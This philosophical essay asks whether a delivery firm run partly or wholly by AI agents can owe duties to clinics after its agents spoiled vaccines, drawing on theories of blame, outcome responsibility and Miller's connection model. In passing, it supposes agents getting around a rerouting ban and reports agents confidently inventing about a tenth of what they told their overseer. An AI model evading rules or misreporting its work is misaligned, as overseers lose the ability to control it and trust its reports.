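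This dispute matters less for the delivery firm than for the swimmers, because Collins and Björnsson disagree about crowds, whereas the firm has a procedure that has been planning routes for months. Björnsson also suggests replacing Collins's premise with one he finds comparatively promising, that an agent can have an obligation only if it can discharge it by responding coherently to the reasons behind it. The four-step argument works just as well with that premise. But he warns that some organized groups may not qualify. Some theories treat obligations as terms of a possible social contract, and a group might lack the lasting existence and interests it would need to be a party to one. The firm has contracts and unpaid bills, so it seems to last long enough, but it is less clear that it has interests of its own.

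Requiring the ability to act on moral reasons excludes some agents that behave well. Collins discusses dogs that have learned to behave gently. Such a dog may treat a toddler exactly as it should, but it does so for treats or approval, not for the reasons that make its behavior right. An AI agent might be in the same position if its developers trained it with rewards to put patients first. The training alone doesn't settle whether it is, because parents also teach children to share by praising them, and many of the children later share for better reasons. The agent's behavior in a situation that nobody rewarded would be better evidence. Suppose a clinic mentions in passing that a parcel labeled "routine" holds the only insulin on a remote ward. An agent that moves the parcel up the queue, explains why, and moves it back when a second supply turns up is at least behaving as if it understands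 the reason.

### What the firm's procedure can supply

Collins sets a low bar for an organization to have duties of its own. It must be a *collective*, meaning a group of agents united under a rationally operated procedure that can attend to moral considerations. Gendreau (2020), reviewing *Group Duties*, explains that a "minimal collective" needs only one member who can use their role to attend to such considerations. Even a dictatorship can qualify if the dictator considers what to do as a leader and doesn't just serve private interests. The original delivery firm easily qualifies because its human director can read the clinics' emails, see why they matter and change the firm's aims.

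Members must also be committed to the procedure and able to have some input into it, though being free to leave is enough input. Gendreau worries about how much members have to know before they count as committed. If a leader sincerely governs for the group's sake but makes decisions by rolling dice, a member who would leave on learning this has agreed to little. The firm's three humans are in a slightly similar position, because they accepted the agents' route planning without knowing everything it might produce. It is hard to say whether the 200 agents are members too, since an AI agent can't resign in any ordinary sense and may not want anything. This makes little difference for the original firm, because the three humans could form a collective and use the agents as equipment, but in the all-AI firm there would be nobody but the agents to form one.

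International relations scholars have faced a version of this problem in deciding which agents in world politics can have duties. Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, counts most states, transnational companies and non-governmental organizations among them. Such a body has an identity beyond its members and a conception of itself as a unit. It can adopt a policy that differs from the position of every member, act on it, look back at the results and revise its own rules. Erskine doesn't require consciousness. She follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in pointing out that we count people as moral agents despite their limited rationality and knowledge, so the threshold can't be very high.

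AI systems still fail Erskine's test because, she thinks, they lack *reflexive autonomy*, the capacity to evaluate and revise the code they run on and to act for their own reasons. Until a machine can do this, its plans and preferences belong to the people who designed and operate it. A naval missile system that finds and fires at targets by itself is autonomous only in a much weaker sense.

Erskine was writing about the systems of 2024 and said the verdict would need reassessing as the technology developed. An AI agent can now rewrite a routing program after a bad week, but that doesn't amount to questioning what the routes are for. A fair test of reflexive autonomy would be whether an agent can examine an aim it has been given and act on its own judgment. Requiring it to have originated its values would exclude most people, who got theirs from parents and teachers. The original firm passes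 this test because its director can do this. The all-AI firm would pass only if its new director could too, and the owners of a delivery company might not want software with that much freedom. The more firmly the owners fix the software's aims, the weaker the case that the duties belong to the firm and not to them.

Erskine supports the claim that a procedure can give an organization duties, but not the conclusion that an agent can have duties without being open to blame. She uses a single threshold for duty and blame, so on her view the original firm has duties and can be blamed when it neglects them.

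### The control objection

None of the firm's humans foresaw the rerouting, and its 200 interacting agents may do something just as unexpected again. We don't usually hold people to duties beyond their control. So a firm that can't predict its own agents may seem unable to have a duty to deliver vaccines safely.

Van de Poel and Sand argue that to have forward-looking responsibility for an outcome, an agent must know at least one feasible way to bring it about. The agent must also be able to monitor that process and intervene well enough to ensure the outcome under normal circumstances. For example, a public transport company is responsible for its passengers' safety, and its director has to see that it hires qualified drivers, buys safe vehicles and inspects them regularly. If a storm or a terrorist attack still hurts passengers, it does not follow that the company lacked this responsibility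 or neglected it.

A duty to repair a harm doesn't require past control over the harm either. Van de Poel and Sand imagine a person who slaps someone during a seizure. Blaming the person would be inappropriate, but if the victim is badly hurt, it seems right that the person should help after the seizure, perhaps by calling a doctor. The delivery firm couldn't have foreseen that the vaccines would spoil, but it can phone a distributor this afternoon and check tomorrow that the doses have arrived.

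Prevention is harder, because it depends on the same agents that caused the trouble. The engineer could forbid them to reroute refrigerated goods, and if they found a way around the rule, the engineer could switch them off and the firm could stop carrying vaccines. An organization has some control even over agents it can't predict if it can shut them down or stop the work they do.

A duty can also require an agent to gain control it doesn't yet have. In another of van de Poel and Sand's examples, a resident upset about dangerous traffic takes responsibility for making the neighborhood safer. She has no power over speed limits or traffic lights, so her new responsibility obliges her to gain more control, for example by organizing her neighbors or running for the city council. Van de Poel and Sand think taking on such responsibilities is usually voluntary and often admirable, like making a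 promise. It may be obligatory when the situation is serious or urgent, when the agent has or could acquire unique capabilities, or when the agent has the right connection to the problem. A firm that advertises refrigerated delivery has arguably taken on such a responsibility voluntarily, so it can't cite poor temperature alarms as a reason for having no duty.

This reply works only for an organization that can carry out its own improvements. HurumoAI's agents assigned tasks and then forgot they had. If an organization decides to install better alarms but loses track of the plan within days, there is little sense in telling it to gain control, and any duty to fix the alarms would have to belong to someone who can remember it.

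### Obligation as accountability

The most serious challenge comes from a theory about what obligations are. *Obligations of Feeling* opens with a passage in which John Stuart Mill says that we call an act wrong only if we mean that the person ought to be punished for it in some way, whether by the law, by other people's opinion or by their own conscience. Mill contrasts wrong acts with failures to do things that we merely wish people would do. We may like people for doing these things and think less of them if they don't, but we admit that they are not bound to do them.

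Stephen Darwall has developed the idea furthest. Darwall (2013) holds in *Bipolar Obligation* that, by definition, an act is morally wrong if and only if it would be blameworthy if done without excuse. On his view, strong moral reasons are not enough to make an act obligatory, because an obligation also involves a demand, which we address to people through attitudes such as resentment and indignation. R. Jay Wallace also uses these attitudes to explain what it is to hold someone to an obligation. More recently, Mason (2023) defends the view in a doctoral thesis, arguing that wrongness, permissibility and requirement can all be analyzed in terms of blameworthiness.

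Suppose the all-AI firm has its $350,000, knows that the clinics need the money and spends it on new vans. If the firm is unfit for blame, Darwall's definition implies that it has done nothing wrong. The clinics can wish it had paid them, as a farmer wishes for rain, and they can try to get its software changed. But saying that the firm had a duty to pay would be expressing a wish about a machine's behavior in moral language.

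Under Mason's formula, whether an agent has violated an obligation depends on whether that agent would be blameworthy if it had no excuse. An agent that nobody can ever fittingly blame would not be. It could be argued that the firm still acted wrongly, because a person who didn't pay their victims and had no excuse would be blameworthy, and the firm's lack of feeling is a sort of permanent excuse. But the same reasoning would imply that a dog that eats a neighbor's dinner has violated an obligation, since a person who did that without an excuse would also be blameworthy, and the dog has not.

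Darwall says that we can intelligibly address a demand only to someone who can regulate their will by recognizing that the demand is legitimate. This is an ability to understand and respond, and it isn't obvious that it includes feeling. If it doesn't, an all-AI firm with good moral understanding could be a proper target of demands and therefore of blame. The argument's conclusion would then be false, but the clinics would be no worse off, because the firm would have its duties and be blameworthy for neglecting them.

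So Darwall's definition frees the all-AI firm from its duties only if one also agrees with Collins that blame requires feeling. The two views are compatible, but together they imply that a tenant who understands perfectly well why people should keep their agreements, yet has never felt guilt, has no obligation to pay the rent. Most people would surely say that the tenant owes the rent. Many would also blame the tenant for not paying, so the example may count against Collins's view of blame as much as against Darwall's view of obligation. It is better evidence that duties don't require feeling than that an agent can have duties without being open to blame.

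The philosopher Bill Wringe objected that Collins's account of duties seemed to leave psychopaths without any. Collins replied that she wasn't sure psychopaths are unable to act on their duties, and that resenting them might be inappropriate even if they can. If that is right, some human beings already have duties although at least one important kind of blame is inappropriate for them.

Some obligations, which Darwall calls bipolar, are also owed *to* someone, and these may depend less on public blame. If the firm promised to deliver by Friday, the clinic can insist on delivery, release the firm from the promise or forgive it for being late, and a passer-by can do none of these things. Darwall reports Wallace's suggestion that relations like this may be more basic than the general demands of morality. If Wallace is right, a clinic's standing to insist or to release might be enough for an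 obligation. Darwall thinks Wallace has it backwards, because wronging a particular person is, other things being equal, also simply wrong. But he mentions that Nietzsche did not object to an older idea of debts between persons, only to treating those debts as grounds for a guilty conscience. The all-AI firm could owe the clinics a debt in that older sense, which they could call in or cancel, though Darwall would deny that such a debt is yet a moral obligation.

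### Holding an organization to a duty without blame

Even if an obligation must be something others can hold an agent to, they don't have to do so by blaming the agent. Mill's list of punishments begins with legal punishment, which can be applied to an agent that has no conscience. Mill also distinguished what is wrong from what is merely undesirable by whether we would want to see the person compelled or only persuaded. By that test, the all-AI firm might well have a duty to pay, since we might well want to see it compelled to.

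The philosopher Derk Pereboom doubts that anyone ever deserves blame in the basic sense, simply for having done wrong. He thinks we can still protest, ask for an explanation and press the wrongdoer to change, in order to protect people and repair relationships. We may also restrain a dangerous person, just as we may quarantine someone who carries a disease, though neither deserves confinement. The clinics could likewise send the firm the temperature logs, ask what happened, reject a bad answer and refuse further deliveries until the routing changes.

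However, Pereboom's wrongdoers are people, who can usually understand a protest. Pereboom has also granted that, if nobody can ever act otherwise than they do, some uses of "ought" may be only recommendations about what would be good, which is uncomfortably close to Mill's wish. This concession rests on a general doubt about free will, not on anything specific to AI, but it means we can't assume that blame-free practices involve duties in the full sense.

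Another possibility is to restructure groups that do harm, and Smiley describes proposals for this by Kenneth Shockley and Neta Crawford. Shockley would dismantle parts of a group, loosen the bonds between its members or remove its harmful norms. Crawford, who writes about armies whose soldiers kill innocent people, would force the organization to apologize, make amends and revise its weapons and rules of engagement. Both call this punishment, and both think the group is at fault in some sense. A regulator could impose similar changes on the all-AI firm without finding it at fault, for example by requiring outside approval for every refrigerated route. But that wouldn't show that the firm had a duty to be better, since a plumber can also repair a leaking pipe, which has no duties.

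The law offers a more developed model. Companies can already have legal duties, so the delivery firm as a whole is an easier case than its agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that under current law AI is property and bears no duties. O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares telling an AI to follow the law with telling a cow or a rock to do so, because at present no law applies to it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who staffs a company with AI agents without human oversight, and observes that the agents' conduct will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, however the law classifies them.

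O'Keefe et al. (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose making AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have rights. They argue that the law could impose duties on an entity without protecting it, since it already protects young children, people in comas and some rivers while expecting little or nothing of them. An agent that can reason about the law and adjust its behavior could therefore have a duty to do so. They add that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require the knife to retract it.

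O'Keefe considers a simpler alternative to giving AI agents actual duties, which is to treat "the agent broke the law" as shorthand for "a human who did the same would have broken the law". O'Keefe prefers actual duties in some cases, partly because AI agents may soon do things that no human could, such as erasing their own memories or handing work to copies of themselves. Actual duties would also help with liability. Under one common doctrine, an employer is liable for what an employee does only if the employee has committed a wrong, and something without duties can't commit one.

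The proposal shows that duties without personhood are legally coherent, but it does not show that they are moral duties, and O'Keefe et al. don't claim that it does. Their stated goal is to protect life, liberty and the rule of law, not necessarily to track metaphysical truth. A knife with a sensor that retracts the blade near human skin would be an excellent product, and a law requiring such sensors would be useful, but the duty would belong to the manufacturer. Their AI agents are more like bearers of duties than the knife is because they can reason about what the law requires and why. O'Keefe et al. also point out that one can doubt whether an AI will ever have emotions and still think it can have intentions, if an intention is largely a plan or disposition to pursue some ends and avoid frustrating them.

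The best way to tell a moral duty from a useful rule is probably to look at how failures are corrected. Suppose a clinic writes to the all-AI firm that half the replacement doses are missing. If a technician has to adjust the software before anything changes, the "duty" is a specification that the software failed to meet. If the firm's agents can recognize that the complaint is justified and send the rest because the clinic's patients need them, the clinic has made a demand and the firm has met it. The agents should also be able to contest a bad complaint, say by showing that the clinic signed for the full number. A court could compel the firm in either case, since we can also restrain things that have no duties, as we do when we fence in dogs.

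A critic could reply that the firm would still have nothing at stake. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says that an AI agent knows the law from books but faces no consequences for its actions. This is a good reason to doubt that threats would motivate the firm as they motivate people, but a weaker reason to deny that it has duties. Someone who pays a debt only out of fear of the consequences is a poor example of acting from duty.

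### How the answer depends on the missing capacity

A sprinkler system detects heat and releases water. It may save more lives than any employee in the building, but if it fails, nobody thinks it neglected a duty. The people who install and inspect it have the duties. A dog is different because it has aims and can be clever in pursuing them. It can also look miserable when its owner shouts. But it doesn't understand why the carpet matters, and an owner who says the dog "ought" to know better is usually joking.

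Children acquire duties gradually. A two-year-old who pushes another child off a swing has no duty to apologize, though a parent may insist on an apology as practice. By about seven, the same child can understand that the other one was hurt and that something is due, and the parent's insistence has become a demand. The child's feelings have also developed by then, so we can't tell from childhood whether the understanding or the feeling made the difference.

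The difference between the two is clearer in organizations. An ordinary company has hundreds of people who can recognize that a customer deserves a refund and feel bad about withholding it. The delivery firm has three such people, and the all-AI firm has only whatever capacity its software has to do either.

| | Pursues aims | Can act on moral reasons | Can feel that it did wrong | Can have duties |
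| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sprinkler system | Hardly | No | No | No |
| Dog | Yes | No | Doubtful | No |
| Young child | Yes | Increasingly | Increasingly | Increasingly |
| Ordinary company | Yes | Yes, through its staff | Arguably, through its staff | Yes |
| Delivery firm | Yes | Yes, through its humans and perhaps its agents | Arguably, through its director | Yes |
| All-AI firm | Yes | Only if its agents can | No | Perhaps, if its agents can act on moral reasons |

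An organization that is unfit for blame because it lacks moral understanding has no duties either. It can't act on reasons it doesn't grasp, and both Collins's premise and Björnsson's replacement exclude it from having duties. An all-AI firm whose agents only imitate moral talk would be in the same category as the dog, or perhaps the sprinkler. Its programmers could usefully give it a rule about paying for spoiled goods, but any duties would belong to the people behind it.

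If the organization lacks only feeling, it can still have duties. It can learn that 40 clinics have no vaccines, see why that matters and act for that reason. Someone who combines Darwall's view of obligation with Collins's view of blame will disagree, and nothing here refutes that combination outright. But it would also mean that a tenant who cannot feel guilt has no duty to pay rent, which seems hard to accept.

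Storrs-Fox doubts the original firm's blameworthiness because the firm couldn't apply its moral grasp to the rerouting. That reason has almost no effect on the firm's duties. By the next morning the director has read the emails, and the firm can apply its moral grasp to everything it does from then on. It may be blameless for the spoilage but still have a duty to help the clinics, and it may become blameworthy if it ignores them.

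The case that the original firm can have duties is therefore fairly strong, as long as its humans can learn of a problem and change what the agents do. For the all-AI firm, the case depends on how well its agents understand and act on moral reasons when nobody has written a rule for the situation, which philosophers can't settle on their own. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. An agent like Luna, which forgot its own attendance policy, may understand a reason well enough when someone points it out but still be too unreliable to look after 40 clinics by itself.

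## What creates a duty to repair or prevent harm when no one is at fault

If the delivery firm can have duties, so can a bakery across the street from one of the 40 clinics. The bakery has money and a manager who knows why children need vaccines, yet nobody would expect it to pay for the spoiled shipment. Neither business is to blame for the loss, so something other than blame must explain why the clinics can make a claim on the delivery firm but not on the bakery.

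The bakery might still owe the clinics some help. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, imagines a group of teenagers who do odd jobs together and come across a child trapped under a fallen bookcase. They have a duty to lift it just because they can. In Collins's main version, the teenagers were moving the bookcase when one of them carelessly let it slip, so they also have to deal with the child's medical bill. If a clinic's refrigerator broke down and the bakery had room in its own, the bakery might likewise have a duty to store the vaccines overnight. It is harder to explain who should pay the bill when nobody was careless.

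### The hiker and the dock

Feinberg (1977) describes a hiker caught in a mountain blizzard in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*. The hiker smashes a window to get into an empty cabin that its owner has locked and boarded up for the winter, then shelters there for three days, eating the owner's food and burning the furniture to keep warm. Feinberg thinks the hiker is clearly justified in doing all this but still has to compensate the owner.

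Feinberg explains this with Judith Thomson's distinction between *infringing* a right, which is acting against it, and *violating* it, which is doing so wrongly. The hiker infringed the owner's property rights without violating them. Feinberg argues against the view that property rights, fully spelled out, contain an exception for emergencies, so that the hiker infringed nothing. On that view, he says, any money the hiker later sent the owner would be charity, whereas almost everyone thinks of it as something like a debt.

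A court reached a similar result in a real case. In November 1905 the steamship Reynolds was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began. By the time the crew finished, at about 10 p.m., the wind had reached 50 miles per hour. The crew signaled for a tug, but none could come. They kept the ship tied up and replaced the lines as they wore out or broke, sometimes with larger ones. The waves kept throwing the ship against the dock, causing $500 of damage.

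In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co.* (1910), the majority agreed with the ship's owner that staying at the dock during a storm was good seamanship and nobody had been negligent. It made the owner pay anyway, because the crew had deliberately saved the ship at the expense of the dock. The majority compared this to a starving man taking food. He may be free of moral guilt, but he should pay once he can. Two judges dissented because they thought the damage was an inevitable accident, and that someone who contracts to let ships use a dock takes the risk of storms.

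The clinics can't rely on these cases alone. The hiker and the ship's crew knowingly used someone else's property to save themselves or the ship. The delivery firm's agents did not foresee that the vaccines would spoil and were not sacrificing them to save anything. The spoiled vaccines look more like a hypothetical the Minnesota Supreme Court described, in which the ship's lines part without negligence, the ship drifts into another dock, and its owner owes nothing.

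The clinics have one advantage over the owner of a dock hit by a drifting ship, which is that they gave their vaccines to a firm that had agreed to keep them cold. The dissenting judges used the contract against the dock owner, but a contract for refrigerated delivery would normally count in the clinics' favor, since they paid so they wouldn't have to worry about the route.

A second difference is that the hiker and the ship's captain are fit for blame but did nothing to deserve it. Their cases show that an innocent agent can have a duty to repair. Whether an agent that is *unfit* for blame can have one depends on where the duty comes from.

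### Honoré and Gardner on the source of the duty

In *Responsibility and Luck* (1988), the legal philosopher Tony Honoré explained responsibility without fault by comparing acting to placing a bet. We take the credit and the profit when our actions turn out well, even if luck played a part, so it is fair that we also bear the losses when they turn out badly. Honoré called this *outcome responsibility* and limited it to those with enough general competence to come out ahead over time, which excludes small children.

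The political philosopher David Miller uses the same term. His *Global Justice and Climate Change* (2008) describes a polluter who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful. If lasting damage is later discovered, Miller holds that the polluter has to clean it up or compensate the victims. He allows exceptions if the causal link is very indirect or if the process that produced the waste also brought large benefits to the wider community. The delivery firm could claim the second exception by arguing that its agents make medicine cheaper to deliver. But the firm sells this service, and the 40 clinics shouldn't have to bear the whole loss so that everyone else can have cheap deliveries.

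Miller has not always described outcome responsibility so broadly. *Collective Remedial Responsibility and Historical Injustice* (Dzah, 2017) reports that his book *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007) limits it to consequences that a reasonable person would have foreseen. That limit could free the firm from outcome responsibility, since three careful people did not foresee the spoilage. Whether it does depends largely on how specific the foresight has to be. Nobody could have predicted that these vaccines would spoil on this road, but anyone who carries vaccines for a living can predict that some will eventually spoil. The firm had bought insurance, so it had at least thought about losing a shipment.

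Outcome responsibility doesn't always create a duty to repair. In Dzah's example, a supplier loses customers to a better one across the street. The better supplier is responsible for this outcome but owes no compensation. If the delivery firm's cheap agents put a human courier out of business, the firm would not have to compensate the courier either. Unlike the clinics, which had a right to their vaccines, the courier had no right to keep those customers.

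Honoré's account requires an agent to be competent but not to be fit for blame. An all-AI firm that had delivered medicines successfully for months would have shown some competence. The argument about fairness is harder to apply to the firm. It is fair to make gamblers cover their losses because they would have kept their winnings, but it isn't clear that an all-AI firm can enjoy winning anything, though its owner can. Honoré's argument may therefore support a claim on the owner better than a claim on the software.

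Another legal philosopher, John Gardner, thought that there is a duty to repair a loss because the reasons behind the original duty still apply after the agent has failed to do what it required. In *What Is Tort Law For?* (2011), he discussed a parent who has promised the children a day at the beach but is kept at work by an emergency. The parent's reasons for taking them still apply after the day has passed. They are now reasons to do the next best thing, such as going to the beach another day.

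The firm had to deliver usable vaccines because it had promised to and because patients needed them. Both reasons still hold after the doses spoil, and they count in favor of sending replacements or, if the firm can't find any, sending the clinics money to buy their own. They apply even if the firm was not at fault and cannot feel remorse. The firm only has to be able to act on reasons, which it must be able to do to have any duties at all. If an all-AI firm can have a duty to deliver vaccines, then on Gardner's view it can also have a duty to replace them.

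However, the argument depends on what the firm's original duty was. If it promised only to take reasonable care, it kept its promise, and its only remaining reason to help is that the clinics' patients need vaccines. The bakery has that reason too. If it promised to deliver usable vaccines, it has failed the clinics even though nobody behaved badly. In *What Do We Remedy?*, Cornell (2020) distinguishes doing *a wrong*, which always has a victim, from doing wrong, which need not have one. Breaking a promise to deliver is plausibly a wrong to the clinics in this sense, whether or not the people who made the promise are to blame.

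### Miller's six ties

So far the choice has been between the firm and a bakery, but in practice there would be other candidates with money or influence. Suppose an investor owns the firm, another company developed the AI model that the firm's agents run on, and a regional health authority is in charge of vaccinating the clinics' patients.

Miller's *connection theory* is a way of choosing between such candidates. As Brooks explains in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, it begins with people in a condition that it would be morally unacceptable to leave them in, and then looks for agents with some connection to them. Miller developed it for nations and global poverty, but Collins states the connections in a way that applies to any agent:

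- **Causal responsibility:** the agent contributed to the victim's situation in a purely causal way.
- **Outcome responsibility:** we can credit or debit the situation to the agent's own agency, even if the agent is blameless.
- **Moral responsibility:** the agent is to blame for the situation.
- **Benefit:** the agent gains from the victim's being in the situation.
- **Capacity:** the agent is especially able to remedy it.
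- **Community:** the agent and the victim belong to a relationship such as a family or a nation.

By assumption nobody is to blame for the vaccines, so moral responsibility drops out. The other ties remain:

| | Cause | Outcome responsibility | Benefit | Capacity | Community |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery firm | Yes | Yes | At most the delivery fee | Up to $600,000 with insurance | Weak |
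| Owner | Remote | Doubtful | Profits from the firm, but not from the loss | Depends on the owner's wealth | Weak |
| AI developer | Indirect | Depends on what it knew | Fees from the firm, but not from the loss | Can change the model | Weak |
| Health authority | No | No | No | Can probably find doses | Strong |

The owner's profits are a fairly weak reason to hold the owner responsible for repairing the harm. Miller gives the example of a man whose grandfather stole a valuable picture, which still hangs in the man's hall. The man should return it to the heir of the person it was stolen from, though he stole nothing. But Miller says the example depends on the original theft. The delivery firm's owner, by contrast, has only the earnings of a lawful business, and nobody gained from the spoilage. The case would be different if the firm kept the fee for delivering vaccines that arrived ruined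 and the owner took that money as profit.

The developer's responsibility depends on what it could know about its customers. In another of Miller's examples, ten travelers foolishly hire a single camel to carry all their bags across a desert. When it collapses under the ninth traveler's load, those who loaded it earlier share the responsibility, because everyone could foresee the collapse. Miller contrasts them with countries that emitted greenhouse gases before anyone understood the danger, and that could not know what later generations would do. A developer that sold a general-purpose model with no idea that someone would let it route vaccines unattended is more like the early emitters, while one that advertised its model for that purpose is more like the travelers.

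The health authority's strongest tie is to the patients. Brooks discusses Miller's example of a missing child, in which everyone has some reason to join the search and the child's parents have an extra one. Brooks thinks Miller was wrong to confine his theory to nations, since people also share valuable identities through a religion or a profession. If Brooks is right, a pharmacist in the next town may have a little more reason than the baker to lend the clinics some doses.

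Nobody was to blame, so setting moral responsibility aside leaves every candidate with the ties it had before. But the lack of blame may still affect how much the firm has to give up. Collins suggests that we can perhaps demand more from an agent who is to blame than from one who is merely able to help. If the firm hands over its whole $350,000, it may have to stop delivering medicines to everyone else. That might be acceptable if the firm had been reckless, but there is a better case for letting a blameless firm keep enough to operate and pay the rest over time. The owner of the Reynolds got no such concession, but paying $500 was very unlikely to ruin a shipping company.

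Miller's theory also covers less than the clinics want. It applies to people whom we can't decently leave as they are, such as patients without vaccines, but not obviously to a prosperous clinic that has lost $22,500 and already bought new doses. That clinic should base its claim on the firm's promise or on Miller's example of a polluter, who has to pay for damage whether or not the victims are badly off.

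### Weighing the ties without a ranking

According to Brooks, Miller thinks none of the ties outweighs the others. When they point to different agents, Miller says that "there is no algorithm" and that we have to rely on our intuitions about their relative importance.

This is a serious weakness if the candidates don't want to pay. The firm can point out that the health authority is better able to find doses. The authority can answer that it didn't spoil any, the developer can say it never touched the shipment, and the owner can say the firm is a separate company. Miller warns that if we assign a duty to humanity in general, everyone can pass it to someone else, and these four organizations can do the same.

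On the other hand, a fixed ranking would often give the wrong answer. Collins imagines an injured mountaineer who needs help down the mountain. If the injury is serious, the strongest member of the team should go, in case the mountaineer needs carrying. If it is minor, a close friend may be the better choice. If someone on the team caused the injury, perhaps that person should go. If the mountaineer's sister caused the injury and is also an excellent climber, her three reasons to help may together amount to a duty, even if none would alone.

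Some of the trouble also comes from treating the vaccine case as one problem, when finding doses and paying for them are separate problems. On the weekend before the clinics run out, finding doses is urgent, so capacity should count for most, and the health authority may have to act first. Once the patients are safe, someone still has to pay for the emergency doses, and it matters more who lost the vaccines and who had promised to deliver them. The firm then has the strongest combination of ties, and the authority could reasonably ask it to pay.

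Dzah proposes first identifying the agents with enough capacity to put things right, and only then comparing their other ties. In his example, a six-year-old covers the living room with toys but is too ill to tidy up. It would be absurd for the parents to insist, so they should ask one of the older children. Brooks (2011), in *Rethinking Remedial Responsibilities*, also argues for replacing Miller's procedure with a two-tier one.

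Nobody should rely on a penniless firm to buy vaccines by Monday. But if lack of capacity removed the firm's duty, an owner could escape that duty by keeping the firm poor. The delivery firm can't cover the full $900,000 even with its insurance, but it would be odd to conclude that it owes nothing. The starving man in the *Vincent* opinion is a better model. He owes the price of the food he took even while he is penniless, and he pays when he can. Someone else may have to help in the meantime. Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice*, also finds capacity too simple a test, and asks in what order corporations and other agents should step in.

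Miller's account is tolerable as philosophy without a ranking, but it is less useful to a clinic manager who has no vaccines and four numbers to call. The firm, the clinics and the health authority could avoid much of the problem by agreeing in advance who will supply emergency doses and who will reimburse the supplier.

### Why prevention depends more on capacity

Unlike the duty to repair, the duty to prevent harm depends on who is about to create the risk and who can reduce it. If the firm stopped carrying vaccines tomorrow, it would have almost nothing left to prevent, but it would still owe the clinics for the last shipment. If it sold its vans and agents to a rival, the rival would have to prevent the next spoilage even though it had never spoiled anything.

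That makes the AI developer much more important. Its causal link to the lost shipment may be too weak to justify requiring it to pay for replacement doses, but if the fault lies in the model, the developer may be able to correct the fault for every customer at once. The health authority could require a temperature sensor in every box. Goodin's question about who can do each task is a better guide here than it was for compensation.

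Basing the duty on capacity alone would still spread it too widely. A rival that discovered the same fault in its own agents could warn the firm with one phone call, and probably should. It doesn't have to send its engineers to fix the firm's software, even if they are better at it. The firm chose to carry vaccines and earns money from doing so, which is a good reason for it to bear most of the cost of making its deliveries safe.

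The accident also means the firm can no longer claim that it didn't know of the risk. Miller thinks the risk of harmful warming had become common knowledge by roughly 1985, and that we can't blame countries for what they emitted before then. For the firm, the equivalent date is the morning the clinics' emails arrived. If the firm changes nothing and the agents spoil a second shipment in the same way a month later, it will be hard to keep assuming that no human was negligent.

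Making the engineer responsible for checking routes may not be enough. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, says that human oversight of an AI system works only if the overseer can understand what the system proposes, knows the moral and legal considerations relevant to each decision, and has time to think about them. One engineer approving the routes of 200 agents would probably start approving them without checking. The firm could keep the number of decisions manageable by sending the engineer only changes to refrigerated shipments.

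### Young's social connection model

Some causes of harm are beyond any one firm's control. Suppose 30 companies use similar AI agents to deliver vaccines. Customers want low prices, so each company cuts its human staff and accepts slightly riskier routes. No company does anything unusual, but every year poor rural clinics lose more vaccines than rich urban ones.

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed her *social connection model* for problems like this. As Buddeberg explains, Young was thinking of the exploitation of sweatshop workers. She thought it wasn't enough to look for someone to hold liable, because each person involved can plead ignorance, point to an employer or say that competition leaves them no choice. Young argued that everyone who takes part in or benefits from the processes that produce an injustice shares a responsibility to change them by working together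 for better institutions. She did not mean the model to replace ordinary liability.

The victims share the responsibility too, which can sound harsh. Young argued that exploited workers know how the system works and have a strong motive to change it, though they may need support from people with more power. In the delivery industry, the rural clinics could compare their temperature records and show that the losses follow a pattern, which no single company could see in its own data.

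Buddeberg applies Young's model to AI. Much of her evidence comes from *Feeding the Machine*, a 2024 study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant. It describes workers, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia, who prepare data for AI systems on very short contracts, with long hours and poor pay. Buddeberg compares their conditions to those in the sweatshops Young wrote about. She concludes that responsibility for AI should go beyond liability for particular damage. In her view, people should keep examining together both whether they develop and use AI justly and the rules by which they judge this.

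On this view, the delivery firm would have responsibilities unrelated to the spoiled vaccines, for instance toward the people who labeled data for its agents. But the model fits the firm's accident badly, because a single lost shipment is not a structural injustice and the clinics don't need a public debate to know whom to contact.

The main objection to Young's model is that a responsibility shared by everyone singles out no one. Buddeberg could answer with Young's view that people's shares depend on their position and power. A developer with 30 delivery companies as customers has a larger share than a patient with a sore arm. But this doesn't settle how large each share is. Iwaki (2024), in *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent*, thinks it is nearly impossible to work out how much each agent contributes to a complex economic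 system or gains from it. It may be much easier to find out what each agent can do to help. Someone still has to coordinate them, and for global problems Iwaki proposes democratic forums where the people affected can agree on who does what.

The philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, on whom Buddeberg also relies, offers a better reply. Apel held that people are jointly responsible for discovering problems and for making sure that someone is assigned to solve them. Everybody can share that kind of responsibility without it being empty. The 30 companies, the clinics and the health authority could meet their share by setting up a body to collect reports of spoiled shipments, with a budget and staff assigned to read them. But if the companies never set it up, the clinics have nobody in particular to complain to under Apel's principle.

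### Looking back in order to prevent

Forward-looking responsibility still requires asking what happened, even when we stop asking whom to blame. Compensation depends on the answer only in part, since the clinics can get new doses before anyone understands why the old ones spoiled. But a firm that doesn't know what went wrong can only guess at how to prevent another loss.

The agents might have rerouted the shipment because its record didn't say that the boxes needed refrigeration. Or the record may have been correct, but the aims the director set gave too much weight to speed. Or the model may tend to lose track of such details in a long chain of messages. The engineer could fix the record, the director would have to change the aims, and only the developer could retrain the model. Capacity matters most for prevention, but the firm can't tell who has it until it knows the cause.

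Dzah quotes a case from the philosopher Anna Stilz that shows what such an inquiry can find. In November 1979 an Air New Zealand flight crashed into Mount Erebus, killing all 257 people on board. Investigators traced the crash mainly to poor organization within the company, which had led to a faulty computer flight plan. Several employees had contributed, but none could reasonably have foreseen the disaster. The airline was at fault for its poor organization. But to protect the next flight, it needed to find out how a wrong route had got into the computer, and punishing any one employee would not have revealed that.

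If the delivery firm asked its agents why they chose the new route, they would give a clear and confident answer that might be false. Ratliff estimated that his agents made up about a tenth of what they told him. To investigate properly, the engineer would need records made at the time, showing what information each agent had and what it passed on. An organization can't create those records after an accident, so its preventive duty has to include keeping them from the first delivery.

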